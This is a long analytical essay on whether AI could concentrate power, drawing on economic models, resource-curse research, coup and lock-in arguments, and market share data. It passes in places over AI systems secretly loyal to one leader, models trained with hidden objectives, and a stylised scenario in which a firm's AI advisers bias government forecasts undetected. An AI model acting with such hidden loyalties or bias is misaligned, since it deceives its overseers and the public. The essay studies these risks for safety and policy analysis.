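In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that some organisations will take years to adopt AI, but he thinks this will only delay its effects. He argues that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that where established companies are slow, startups can help them adopt it or take their customers. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he says he allowed that long partly because adoption is slow. His company sells AI to businesses, so he benefits if people believe adoption will be quick. But he also talks to many customers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases involve machines that could not help with their own adoption.

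Expert forecasts are inconclusive. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't expect the chance of full automation of labour to reach 50% until 2116.

Slow adoption of AI counts most against forecasts in which one company leaps ahead and reorganises the economy in a few years. A seizure of power with automated forces could still happen even if only the army and police adopted AI quickly, as armies sometimes do with new technology in wartime. Gradual disempowerment could still occur over decades. Voters would have more time to react, but there might be no single event to prompt them.

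### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply similar reasoning to the government's budget. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. States and companies look after people who bring them money or who can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI will do people's work better and more cheaply, so the money will come from AI and the firms that own it.
3. People who no longer produce anything will find it harder to threaten anybody.
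4. States and companies will therefore stop investing in people.

Drago and Laine's main example is schools. Parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but a government that expects no future tax from the pupils has less reason to fund the school. They compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals, and expect AI to be worse. An oil state still needs people to run its wells and has to plan for when the oil is gone, whereas AI would not run out and could replace officials and soldiers too.

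They say the curse is taking hold when taxes on AI firms make up a share of government revenue similar to oil's share in Norway or Saudi Arabia, which is about 30 percent and 75 percent respectively. In 2022, all corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue. The test is useful because anybody can look up the figures, but Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world, so a government can pass the threshold without neglecting its people.

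Norway's example suggests that the first premise is weak because governments may serve citizens for reasons that have little to do with the taxes citizens pay. Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this.

### What oil money did to governments

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor when long-serving autocrats took power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by arguing that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt spent money on welfare, while those who felt safe kept it for themselves and their friends.

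Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler's fear of revolt would protect people in an automated autocracy. A ruler who bought off one revolt could return to repression later, and better surveillance and cheap drones might let him stop the next revolt before it started. Their reply is sensible, but it depends on a separate argument about automated police, so the loss of tax revenue alone would not produce a regime like Equatorial Guinea's.

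Stephen Haber, a co-author of *Fragile by Design*, has questioned whether oil causes autocracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), he and Victor Menaldo object to studies that only compare oil states with other states, because something earlier in a country's history may explain both its politics and its reliance on oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods to see whether each became more autocratic as it relied more on resources. In general the countries did not, and some tests even pointed towards the opposite effect.

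Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the long period as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Andersen and Ross argue that after governments took over the industry and its income, oil did make it harder for autocracies to become democracies. Their finding is narrower than the popular idea of a resource curse, because it concerns dictators lasting longer and does not show that oil money destroys democracies.

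*The Intelligence Curse* itself cites work by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) that supports this distinction. Most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that had been fairly democratic beforehand did not. Norway saved its oil income in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns against too much optimism about copying Norway's example, because the country had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials and an active press.

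The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the curse. Income that doesn't depend on citizens seems to help autocrats survive, at least when the government collects it, but is much less dangerous to a democracy that already works. This pattern has exceptions, since Venezuela slid into autocracy after about forty years of elected government. Oil also leaves most people employed in other jobs. Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so even Norway's experience doesn't show what would happen if a new source of revenue also replaced voters' labour.

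The disagreement between Haber and Ross also matters for AI. If it matters who collects the income, a government that taxes AI firms lightly will not become a rentier state, because the income will go to shareholders. A government that owns large parts of those firms would be closer to the oil states of the 1970s.

### Votes that do not depend on a job

Drago and Laine's first premise raises another difficulty, because it counts voting among the ways people can threaten the powerful, and no modern democracy makes a vote depend on having a job. Retired people produce little and cannot strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. The comparison is imperfect, since working people support pensions that they hope to draw one day, but it does show that a large group can keep political power after it stops being economically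 useful.

Drago and Laine reply that institutions bend to incentives in the long run. One of their examples comes from McInnes and colleagues, whose *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) traces how competition between states shapes societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies of infantry, and power and wealth then spread more widely. The example supports the claim that military technology can shape politics, but a later invention undid the concentration of power it describes.

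80,000 Hours worries more about timing than incentives. If AI changed the economy very fast, a lot could happen between elections, and lobbying or misinformation could distort the next vote. Elections also matter only if officials obey the results.

### Soldiers and officials who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a handful of people take over a country with nobody in a position to refuse their orders. Their argument has three premises. The first is that seizing and keeping a state has always required many people to cooperate. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election, for example, needs help from many people, and some of them may refuse. The second is that AI systems could take over those people's work. The third is that these systems could be loyal, openly or secretly, to one leader or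 a small group instead of to the law.

A small force can seize power when larger ones stand aside, whether from confusion, fear or sympathy. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours notes that sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Yet coups almost never happen in mature democracies, probably because anyone planning one expects most soldiers and officials to resist. If machines did those jobs, the chance of resistance would depend only on who controlled the machines.

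The third premise is the most fragile because people can still make it false. A legislature could require military systems to obey the law, demand approval from more than one authority for serious actions, and let outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties. Researchers have trained AI models to pursue hidden objectives, but so far these have been simple and easy to detect. Armies have their own reasons to be careful with weapons that might fail or attack their own side. But a government in a race with a rival might deploy the systems before it had put the safeguards in place. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. Even so, a single such weapon would leave nearly all of the army's human soldiers in place.

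Amodei shares this fear, which he describes as too few "fingers on the button". He ranks AI companies below governments as a threat of this kind because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what a company would need to do to rule by force is illegal or would at least look very suspicious. When applied to an alliance of AI firms and officials, the argument therefore depends on the government taking part or on a company deceiving it.

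### Fortunes in the trillions

The essay also describes a route to concentrated power that doesn't require soldiers. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population. If AI removed that need while a few people collected most of the income, they could gain effective control over government policy, and everyone else would have no economic leverage to oppose them.

Amodei compares the fortunes AI could create with John D. Rockefeller's, which came to about 2 percent of American output in his day, a share that would be about $600 billion now. Elon Musk was already worth roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the firms that build on them taking in about $3 trillion a year, with a market value of about $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. That revenue would be nearly 3 percent of present world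 output, compared with 0.6 percent for Walmart. These figures are a forecast, and Fortune (2026) pointed out at the time that Anthropic and most other companies that only build models were losing a great deal of money, and that Anthropic had told investors it expected to break even by the end of 2028.

A second part of Amodei's argument deals more directly with the alliance between AI firms and government. Data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, so a government that wants growth has a stake in the firms that build them. He already sees the effects in the government's opposition to AI regulation and in technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government. The opposition to regulation suggests that the firms have influence, but their reluctance to criticise could just as well mean that they are afraid. Amodei also reports that Anthropic's value rose more than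 sixfold during a year in which it publicly disagreed with the administration, so evidently not every firm has to stay silent to succeed.

The step from wealth to control is doubtful. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil despite his money, though the break-up left him richer. Very rich people also want different things and spend money against one another. Amodei warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax on extreme wealth, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". That warning makes sense only if the public can still tax billionaires against their will. He proposes progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge is generous, but the public cannot rely on the goodwill of whoever becomes rich.

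### Why strikes, revolts and old age might no longer end a regime

Further arguments are needed to explain why a few people who gained power this way would never lose it. One is that automation would make strikes and mutinies less effective. Another is that a regime with no strong foreign enemies left could not lose a war. 80,000 Hours adds that even a ruler's death might change little, because AI systems could continue to enforce the ruler's wishes.

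Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this last idea in *AGI and Lock-In*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work people can do. Human institutions drift from their original aims because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently. A digital record can be preserved by keeping enough copies and correcting errors, and AI systems could keep checking one another against the original and replace any that had changed. The paper argues that an institution could keep the same aims for millions of years if three conditions held: someone could record its aims precisely enough, AI systems could pursue them faithfully, and no rival could overpower it.

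The second premise assumes that developers will have learned how to make very capable AI reliably do what they intend. If they haven't, a ruler who hands his army to machines may lose power to them, though the public would gain nothing from that. Rulers who suspect they could lose power this way might not take the risk.

The strongest objections are to the premise about rivals. Generals, legislators, competing companies and most of the rich would lose if one small group took everything, and today they have the means to resist. 80,000 Hours counts this among its best reasons for hope, but it also warns that those who stand to gain are already powerful and can hide what they are doing, and that people who believe a rival is about to seize power may try to seize it first.

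The survival of several rival powers also does little for the people inside each of them unless some of their own leaders want popular support. Amodei describes a world split into several autocratic blocs, none able to conquer the others, whose people have no AI of their own to resist with. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might let states make permanently binding commitments, and that one state could then use threats to force others to recognise its regime for ever.

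The claim also doesn't require a regime to last anywhere near millions of years, since one that outlasted its subjects' children would already be catastrophic. Such a regime would only need better control of its soldiers and successors than past regimes had, not perfect records or faithful machines.

### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours illustrates its argument with a story about an invented company, Apex AI, and describes the story as very stylised. The table matches the story's events to the five steps of the claim about an alliance. The last column gives possible changes that could have altered the story's course.

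| When | What happens | Step | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its rivals follow within months | 1: few firms lead | Rivals catch up, or automated research soon yields less |
| After 2029 | Fearing China, the US government merges American AI work into Project Fortress; Apex gets three of nine seats on its council and supplies the council's security, data and AI advisers | 3: government depends on firms | Several suppliers, none with a seat |
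| By 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, unemployment rises, and only insiders can use the best AI | 3, and the start of 4: checks weaken | Wider access to the best models; shares for the public |
| 2032 | The president wants to stop Apex from merging with Paradox AI, which would give them 60 percent of American AI computing; the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal dies | 1 and 4 | Forecasts from people who don't use Apex's systems |
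| By 2035 | The two firms' systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news | 4, approaching 5: reversal infeasible | Independent audits and a press with its own sources |

Step two is missing from the story, in which no bank, bondholder or insurer appears and Apex needs no rescue. The best-known illustration of extreme power concentration through AI is therefore about companies and government, and the story would be the same if Apex had paid for everything in cash. Anyone who thinks finance is essential would have to add it, perhaps by having lenders who stand to lose heavily support the merger.

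Apex holds only a third of the council's seats, so the other members could outvote it at any time. The story depends on Apex's AI systems favouring Apex for years without anyone finding out. 80,000 Hours explains that less advanced models could not detect the bias. But Paradox also builds advanced models, and it would have gained a great deal by exposing Apex before the two firms agreed to merge. Foreign intelligence services would also have every reason to look for bias. Years of undetected bias seem less likely than the early lead or the government's panic about China.

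If the American economy triples between 2029 and 2035, it grows by about 20 percent a year, the top of the range that Amodei, an optimist, suggests AI could sustain. If the United States starts with a quarter of world output and other countries stagnate, it ends with half, though those countries would presumably try to buy or copy the technology. According to 80,000 Hours, a country with about half of world output could begin to outgrow the rest of the world combined, provided that it gave up gains from trade, stopped its technology from leaking and kept its own factions together.

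By the end of the story, the executives are strong enough to take over openly but too comfortable to try. The story doesn't show whether step five happens, and it doesn't rule out that a later president, a quarrel between the two firms or a leaked document could undo their position.

### Would concentrated power be safer?

Some people might accept concentrated power as the lesser evil. A single developer would have no competitors to beat, and could take more time to make its systems safe. Great powers could not fight a war over AI if one of them had already won the race to develop it. If only one organisation had AI capable of designing a biological weapon, terrorists would find it harder to get access to that AI. 80,000 Hours takes these points seriously. It also considers whether secure rulers might be gentler, since much repression exists to keep rulers in power, but doesn't find this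 persuasive.

In reply, it argues that regulation, international agreements and technical research could reduce the same dangers without a single winner. It also argues that the struggle to become that winner could be more dangerous than ordinary competition, because every contestant would fear losing everything. The second reply seems stronger, because the case for concentration compares today's race with a world in which the race is over and leaves out the transition between them.

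Drago and Laine object that nobody could do anything if the one actor in control were corrupt, or became so at the next transfer of power. They point out that Marxist theory promised a temporary dictatorship after which the state would wither away, and that Stalin inherited the dictatorship. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose attempts to confine advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because such attempts would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

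The argument is more convincing for narrow restrictions. A government can forbid developers to offer the public help with pathogens and still let many companies compete to sell other AI services. Some measures reduce both dangers. An audit that finds an AI system secretly serving its maker might also find one pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Other measures involve a trade-off, since giving officials more control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. 80,000 Hours concludes that it is unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks overall.

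Those risks could also cause power to concentrate. Drago and Laine expect governments to take central control of AI if it clearly caused a disaster that killed many people, and they doubt that governments would give that control back. They therefore want defences against engineered pandemics and runaway AI in place beforehand, so that nobody has a good reason to centralise control. On this view, people who fear concentrated power should want AI to be safe almost as much as people who fear AI itself.

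## What economic models say about who gains from AI

The arguments that AI could make power permanent assume that a few firms will sell most of the AI, that its owners will collect income that used to go to workers, and that whoever leads may outgrow everyone else. Economists have simple models for each of these claims that show which numbers would have to be high or low for it to be true, though none of the models is a forecast.

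### How many sellers a market can support

Training a general AI model costs much more than adapting it to a particular task or running it for a single request, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and such spending on leading models had been roughly tripling each year. The same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a firm with many customers can spread its training costs over far more sales than a small rival can.

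Some invented figures show how this limits the number of sellers. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models whatever the price, and the sellers are identical. Each seller decides how much to supply, knowing that more supply lowers the price. In this standard model, called Cournot competition, n sellers together keep 1/n of the revenue after paying their running costs, so each keeps $100 billion divided by n². With five sellers, each keeps $4 billion. If training costs each seller $4 billion a year, all five break even, but if a sixth entered, each would keep only about $2.8 billion and all six would lose money.

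If training costs triple to $12 billion and the market doesn't grow, only two firms can cover their costs. If customers' spending also triples, five firms can do so again. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or expected profits will rise faster.

Who gains also depends on how hard the firms compete. If customers treat the models as interchangeable and always buy the cheapest, the price falls to the running cost and nobody recovers the money spent on training. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point. Low prices are good for customers, but they are poor evidence that many sellers will last. Many digital platforms also lost money for years, until most gave up and the few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

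Users' conversations could help a leading AI firm stay ahead by providing data to train its next model. Korinek and Vipra consider this a real advantage but not the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that firms that are behind can gain more from extra data if each new batch improves a model less than the last. Unlike members of a social network, ChatGPT users gain little directly when others join, though habit still keeps many from switching. AI that helps develop AI may provide a more powerful kind of feedback. A firm with better internal models would build the next one sooner and could pull further ahead each time, as long as progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

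Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as far ahead of other models. They had to revise that picture because, by November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. Entering the market was expensive, but a rich newcomer could do it quickly. Elon Musk's xAI had by then reached third place in a popular ranking, within 17 months of its founding.

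Now suppose a firm can copy a leading model for $250 million, perhaps by training its own model on the leader's answers. The market in the example then has room for 20 sellers, but each keeps only $250 million, so a firm that spent $4 billion on the original loses nearly all of its investment.

Whether anybody would still pay to train an original model depends on how long copying takes. The two firms that spend $12 billion each on training keep about $2.1 billion a month each while they have the market to themselves. If copies arrive after six months and eliminate the margin, both firms will have just recovered their costs. If copies arrive after three months, they lose about half of what they spent. Cheap imitation therefore makes a lasting rent unlikely, but it could also leave too little money for original training, unless a government or a company with other sources of income pays for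 it.

Even when many firms compete to sell AI models, a company elsewhere in the supply chain can earn excess profits. Korinek and Vipra contrast the fierce competition among model developers with the market for AI chips, which one company dominated. If developers have nowhere else to buy chips, the chip maker can raise its price until it takes most of what they would have earned. A large cloud provider can do something similar if it has an exclusive contract to run a developer's models.

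### Why one number decides how labour and capital divide income

A second model divides a whole country's income between people who work and people who own things. Output Y comes from labour L and capital K, which here means machines, buildings and software:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

The weight a reflects how important capital is in production. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using machines, firms use s percent more machines per worker. When markets are competitive, workers and owners of machines each earn what the last unit they supply adds to output, and capital's share of income is:

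a(K/L)^r / [a(K/L)^r + 1 − a]

The table gives this share for a = 0.4. K/L = 1 stands for the amount of capital per worker at the start.

| Capital per worker (K/L) | s = 0.7 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 59% |
| 100 | 8% | 40% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 40% | 87% |

Each extra machine is worth less than the one before. When s is below 1, the value of a machine falls faster than the number of machines grows, because there aren't enough people to operate them all. Owners then get a smaller share of income as they accumulate more machines. When s is above 1, the machines can do much of the work without people, so their value falls more slowly and the owners' share grows. The same number of machines gives owners 3 percent of income or 87 percent, depending on s.

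Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. With s = 1.5, a thousandfold increase in capital per worker cuts labour's share from 60 percent to 13 percent, but total output grows so much that wages rise to about 21 times their original level. Workers would be far richer but have much less economic weight. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

The example holds the parameter a constant, but new technology can change it. The economist Paul Krugman points out that David Ricardo had concluded by 1821 that machinery often harms workers, because an invention can reduce the demand for labour while raising the demand for capital. If AI took over enough tasks to raise a from 0.4 to 0.6, capital's share would rise to 60 percent at K/L = 1 for any value of s, and wages could fall.

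The recent fall in labour's share is consistent with an s above or below 1. Mullin (2019), in *Too Much Capital, or Too Little?*, describes two schools of economists who explain the fall in opposite ways. One attributes it to an abundance of capital, which fits an s above 1. The other thinks capital has become scarce relative to workers whom technology has made more productive, which would raise capital's share if s is below 1.

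### Trammell and Patel on inequality after automation

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate until a shock such as a war disperses it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. His argument requires that machines can easily replace labour (in economic terms, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1). In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have not easily replaced labour, at least in the United States. They expect this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. Past estimates would then be a poor guide, because none of them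 covers machines that can operate other machines.

If almost all income came from capital, inequality of income would resemble inequality of ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in listed companies it is probably well over 0.9, since the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of them and the poorer half own 1 percent. The poorer half keep about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy.

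Trammell and Patel think that income inequality could settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the rich tend to save more, and they can buy into private companies that small savers can't invest in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If these differences in saving and investment access persisted after automation, inequality would keep growing, because wages would no longer rise enough to correct it.

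Poor countries would also lose their best way to catch up with rich ones, which has been to import machinery for workers who had too little of it. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital or its income could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

### The replies

The economist Brian Albrecht objects that a rising capital share is very different from one that reaches 100 percent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, labour's share can vanish only if capital grows without limit. But savers will keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation (the value that machines lose each year) and compensates them for waiting.

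To apply this to the table, suppose capital earns 12 percent a year before depreciation at K/L = 1, and savers need 8 percent, with 5 to cover depreciation and 3 to reward them for waiting. With s = 1.5, they stop adding capital once the amount per worker has roughly tripled, which brings capital's share to 49 percent. At K/L = 1,000 the return would be only about 2.5 percent, too little even to replace worn-out machines. Saving alone would therefore never bring capital's share to 87 percent. AI would also have to make the machines much more productive or much cheaper to build.

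Trammell and Patel do expect this, because they imagine robots that build more robots. Albrecht replies that rapid progress also makes last year's robots obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year, savers need a return of about 33 percent, however much equipment already exists. This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must approach zero, but it is less reassuring about inequality. Albrecht finds a capital share of 70 percent possible, and that would be far above historical levels.

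Albrecht also doubts that a capital tax would help workers. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax and the government takes half of the return, firms can use only machines that earn at least 8 percent. They buy fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad but could not stop them from spending it instead of saving.

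The argument assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at a 4 percent return and none below it. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), the return on wealth is higher than the rate that compensates savers for waiting. The gap is pσα, where p is the yearly chance that a household loses its fortune, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. With invented values of p = 4 percent and σ = 2, the gap grows from 2.4 to 4 percentage points when α rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Automation raises α, so in this model it makes existing fortunes grow faster. The gap also suggests that owners would bear part of a capital tax, because they earn more than the minimum return that would persuade them to save.

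A government could also hand out the revenue, which might leave people better off even if wages fell. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition under which all national income goes to the owners of capital, and favour a tax-funded basic income as a remedy.

Others question whether people would stop paying for human work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* acknowledges, in a follow-up to the essay, that some goods require people by definition, such as a concert with live performers. If people spent most of their new wealth on such goods, labour could keep a substantial share of income even after robots matched the skill of human performers.

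In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he thinks some of their unstated premises are absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own the capital and that very capable AI systems will respect human property law. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, they would end up with most of it. Mowshowitz is also less troubled by inequality itself. If everyone were rich and safe, he wouldn't mind somebody else owning a galaxy, though he grants that great wealth can turn into power.

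### Outgrowing everyone else

An actor that grows faster than everyone else for long enough ends up with nearly everything. Suppose a company or country produces 1 percent of world output and grows by 50 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. If x is its share after t years, then:

x / (1 − x) = (1/99) × (1.5/1.03)^t

It produces half of world output after about 12 years and 99 percent after about 24. By then its output is roughly 20,000 times its starting level, or 200 times today's world output.

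The result is very sensitive to how fast and how long the actor grows. If it grew by 10 percent a year, it would need about 70 years to reach half of the world's income. If the 50 percent growth lasted only five years and then slowed to 3 percent, its share would settle at about 6 percent. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson called even 30 percent annual growth "wholly unprecedented" for the world economy. Young companies often grow by 50 percent or more by winning customers, but a company that already had half the world's income would soon run out of new ones. To keep growing, it would have to build its own machines, supply its own energy and become something like an economy of its own.

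Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, gives a reason growth might speed up. If machines can do all the work, more output pays for more machine workers, which produce still more. In the simplest version, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so the leader's share keeps rising even if everyone has the same technology. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and examines several objections.

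Countries that trade with one another grow as one economy, so if the United States had 25 percent of world output and cut itself off, the other 75 percent could outgrow it. 80,000 Hours therefore puts the threshold for one country to outgrow the rest at about half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar advance could give the United States about 70 percent. But Britain started from a much smaller share, and one precedent is weak support for a forecast.

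Imitation is the objection that worries him most. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. American AI might also spread through ordinary business, for example by teaching German factory workers to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, and if several AI companies competed for the contract, the German firms might keep most of the gains. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that secrets would leak less once AI systems did all the sensitive work, since no human employees would know enough to sell those secrets.

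Scarce inputs could slow the leader too. No country can make advanced chips on its own, and an economy that doubles every two years would soon need far more energy and minerals than anyone now produces. A few tasks that machines could not do might also limit growth in the rest of the economy.

Taxes would slow the actor's growth by reducing what it can reinvest. If a government took half of that money and growth fell to 25 percent a year, the actor would need about 24 years instead of 12 to reach half of world output. Trammell and Patel warn that investors could also escape taxes more quickly if capital were highly productive. If capital earned 100 percent a year, they could make one country's capital stock more than twice as large as another's within a year by putting all new investment there.

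Forethought considers it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world, though less likely than a country doing so. A company would find this harder because it can't ban technology exports or exempt itself from tax. It would need a government to do both for it, and this is how an alliance would help it most.

### Why AI firms might not keep the gains

Capital's share of income includes the rent from a flat, the profits of a power station and the earnings of a small bakery, so even a very high share would not show how much went to AI developers. Trammell and Patel observe that the developers of a new technology have usually captured only a small part of the gains. Most of the growth that railways made possible, for example, went to people who bought and sold the goods they carried.

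Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that capital's share of national income rises to 60 percent and AI developers earn a tenth of all capital income, or 6 percent of national income. A 30 percent tax would leave them with 4.2 percent. If pension funds and small savers own half of the shares, large shareholders would receive 2.1 percent. Strong competition among developers would shrink all these amounts, because customers would get the gains through lower prices.

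Much depends on who owns the shares. Pension funds invest for millions of people, and governments can buy shares through public wealth funds. But American share ownership is very unequal, so the gains are unlikely to be spread evenly without deliberate policy. If only a few hundred people receive it, 2.1 percent of a country's income is an enormous amount. Wide share ownership also spreads income more than control, since a retired teacher may receive dividends from an AI company without having any influence over what its managers ask of a government.

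### What happens when governments enter the models

These models take property, contracts and taxes as given. They calculate the same share of income for capital whether a million people own the machines or one person does. They don't model an owner who pays for an election campaign, or a minister who needs the owner's help. Korinek and Vipra say that concentrated control of very advanced AI would probably bring unprecedented power, but they don't explain how in their account of costs and competition.

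Piketty doubted that technology was the main reason for capital's growing share. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he wrote that an elasticity slightly above 1 would be enough to produce the increase, but he found it more plausible to blame weaker unions, globalisation and countries competing for investors. All of these affect bargaining power, and governments have some control over them.

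Trammell and Patel discuss politics outside their model. They expect redistribution to become easier in some respects as long as democracy lasts, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard. They also suggest that people might keep some power after losing their jobs because they could still do a great deal of damage. Kulveit replied that people would lose their capacity for useful violence too, and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him.

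Political decisions can also change the numbers in a model. In the example with training costs of $4 billion, five developers just cover their costs, and cheap copying leaves no rent for anyone. If a government banned copying and licensed only two developers, as Díaz limited who could open a bank in Mexico, each would keep $25 billion a year, or $21 billion more than it spent on training. The two firms could afford to spend heavily to keep their licences.

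## Market data: how few firms lead in AI, and for how long

An AI product depends on at least five layers: chip design, chip manufacturing, cloud data centres that hold many thousands of chips, the models developers train there, and the applications built around those models. The first step of the claim is that a few firms control leading AI and its income. The evidence for this varies by layer, because some layers have one dominant firm while others have several close competitors.

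### How economists measure concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies call a market "highly concentrated" if it scores above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms is above that threshold, at 2,000, while one split equally among six is below it, at 1,667.

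Because the index squares each firm's market share, the largest firms account for most of it, and their shares alone give a useful minimum for the total. The index is also related to profit. In the earlier Cournot example, five equal sellers kept a fifth of their revenue after running costs, and their index of 2,000 is a fifth of the maximum. Real firms may compete more or less fiercely than that model assumes.

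### The five layers

In chip design, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83 percent of sales by value, which alone puts the index near 6,900. The 83 percent figure probably overstates Nvidia's share of computing power, because its chips are expensive and because sales data can miss chips that companies design for their own data centres. Google has designed such chips, called TPUs, for years and has begun to supply them to others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

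A customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes both. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC took about 71 percent of the revenue of the world's contract chip makers in the third quarter of 2025, and Samsung about 7 percent. Those figures cover chips of all kinds, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, from the Dutch company ASML, the only company that makes them.

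Cloud computing is less concentrated than its reputation suggests. Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13, which gives a concentration index of a little over 1,400. Ownership of AI chips is also spread among several companies. Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024, though Stead and Hobbs attribute about the same share to only three companies. If the five companies held equal shares of that two-thirds, they would contribute only about 890 to the index. A more uneven split, such as 25, 15, 12, 9 and 6 percent, would contribute about 1,100. But a developer needs a very large number of chips at once to train a leading model, and far fewer companies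 can supply that than can rent out a few servers.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in that result. Its estimates for 2023 were 50 percent for OpenAI, 12 percent for Anthropic and 7 percent for Google. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration was therefore at least 2,690 in 2023 and at least 2,770 in 2025. By that measure, concentration hardly changed, although OpenAI lost nearly half its share and Anthropic overtook it.

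AI applications are too varied for a single figure, but the web traffic firm Similarweb tracks visits to the websites of general chatbots. ChatGPT's share of these visits fell from about 87 percent to about 65 percent in the year to January 2026, while Google Gemini's rose from about 6 percent to about 21 percent. These figures leave out phone apps and the AI inside search engines and office software, where Google and Microsoft are strong.

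| Layer | Largest shares | Measured by | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
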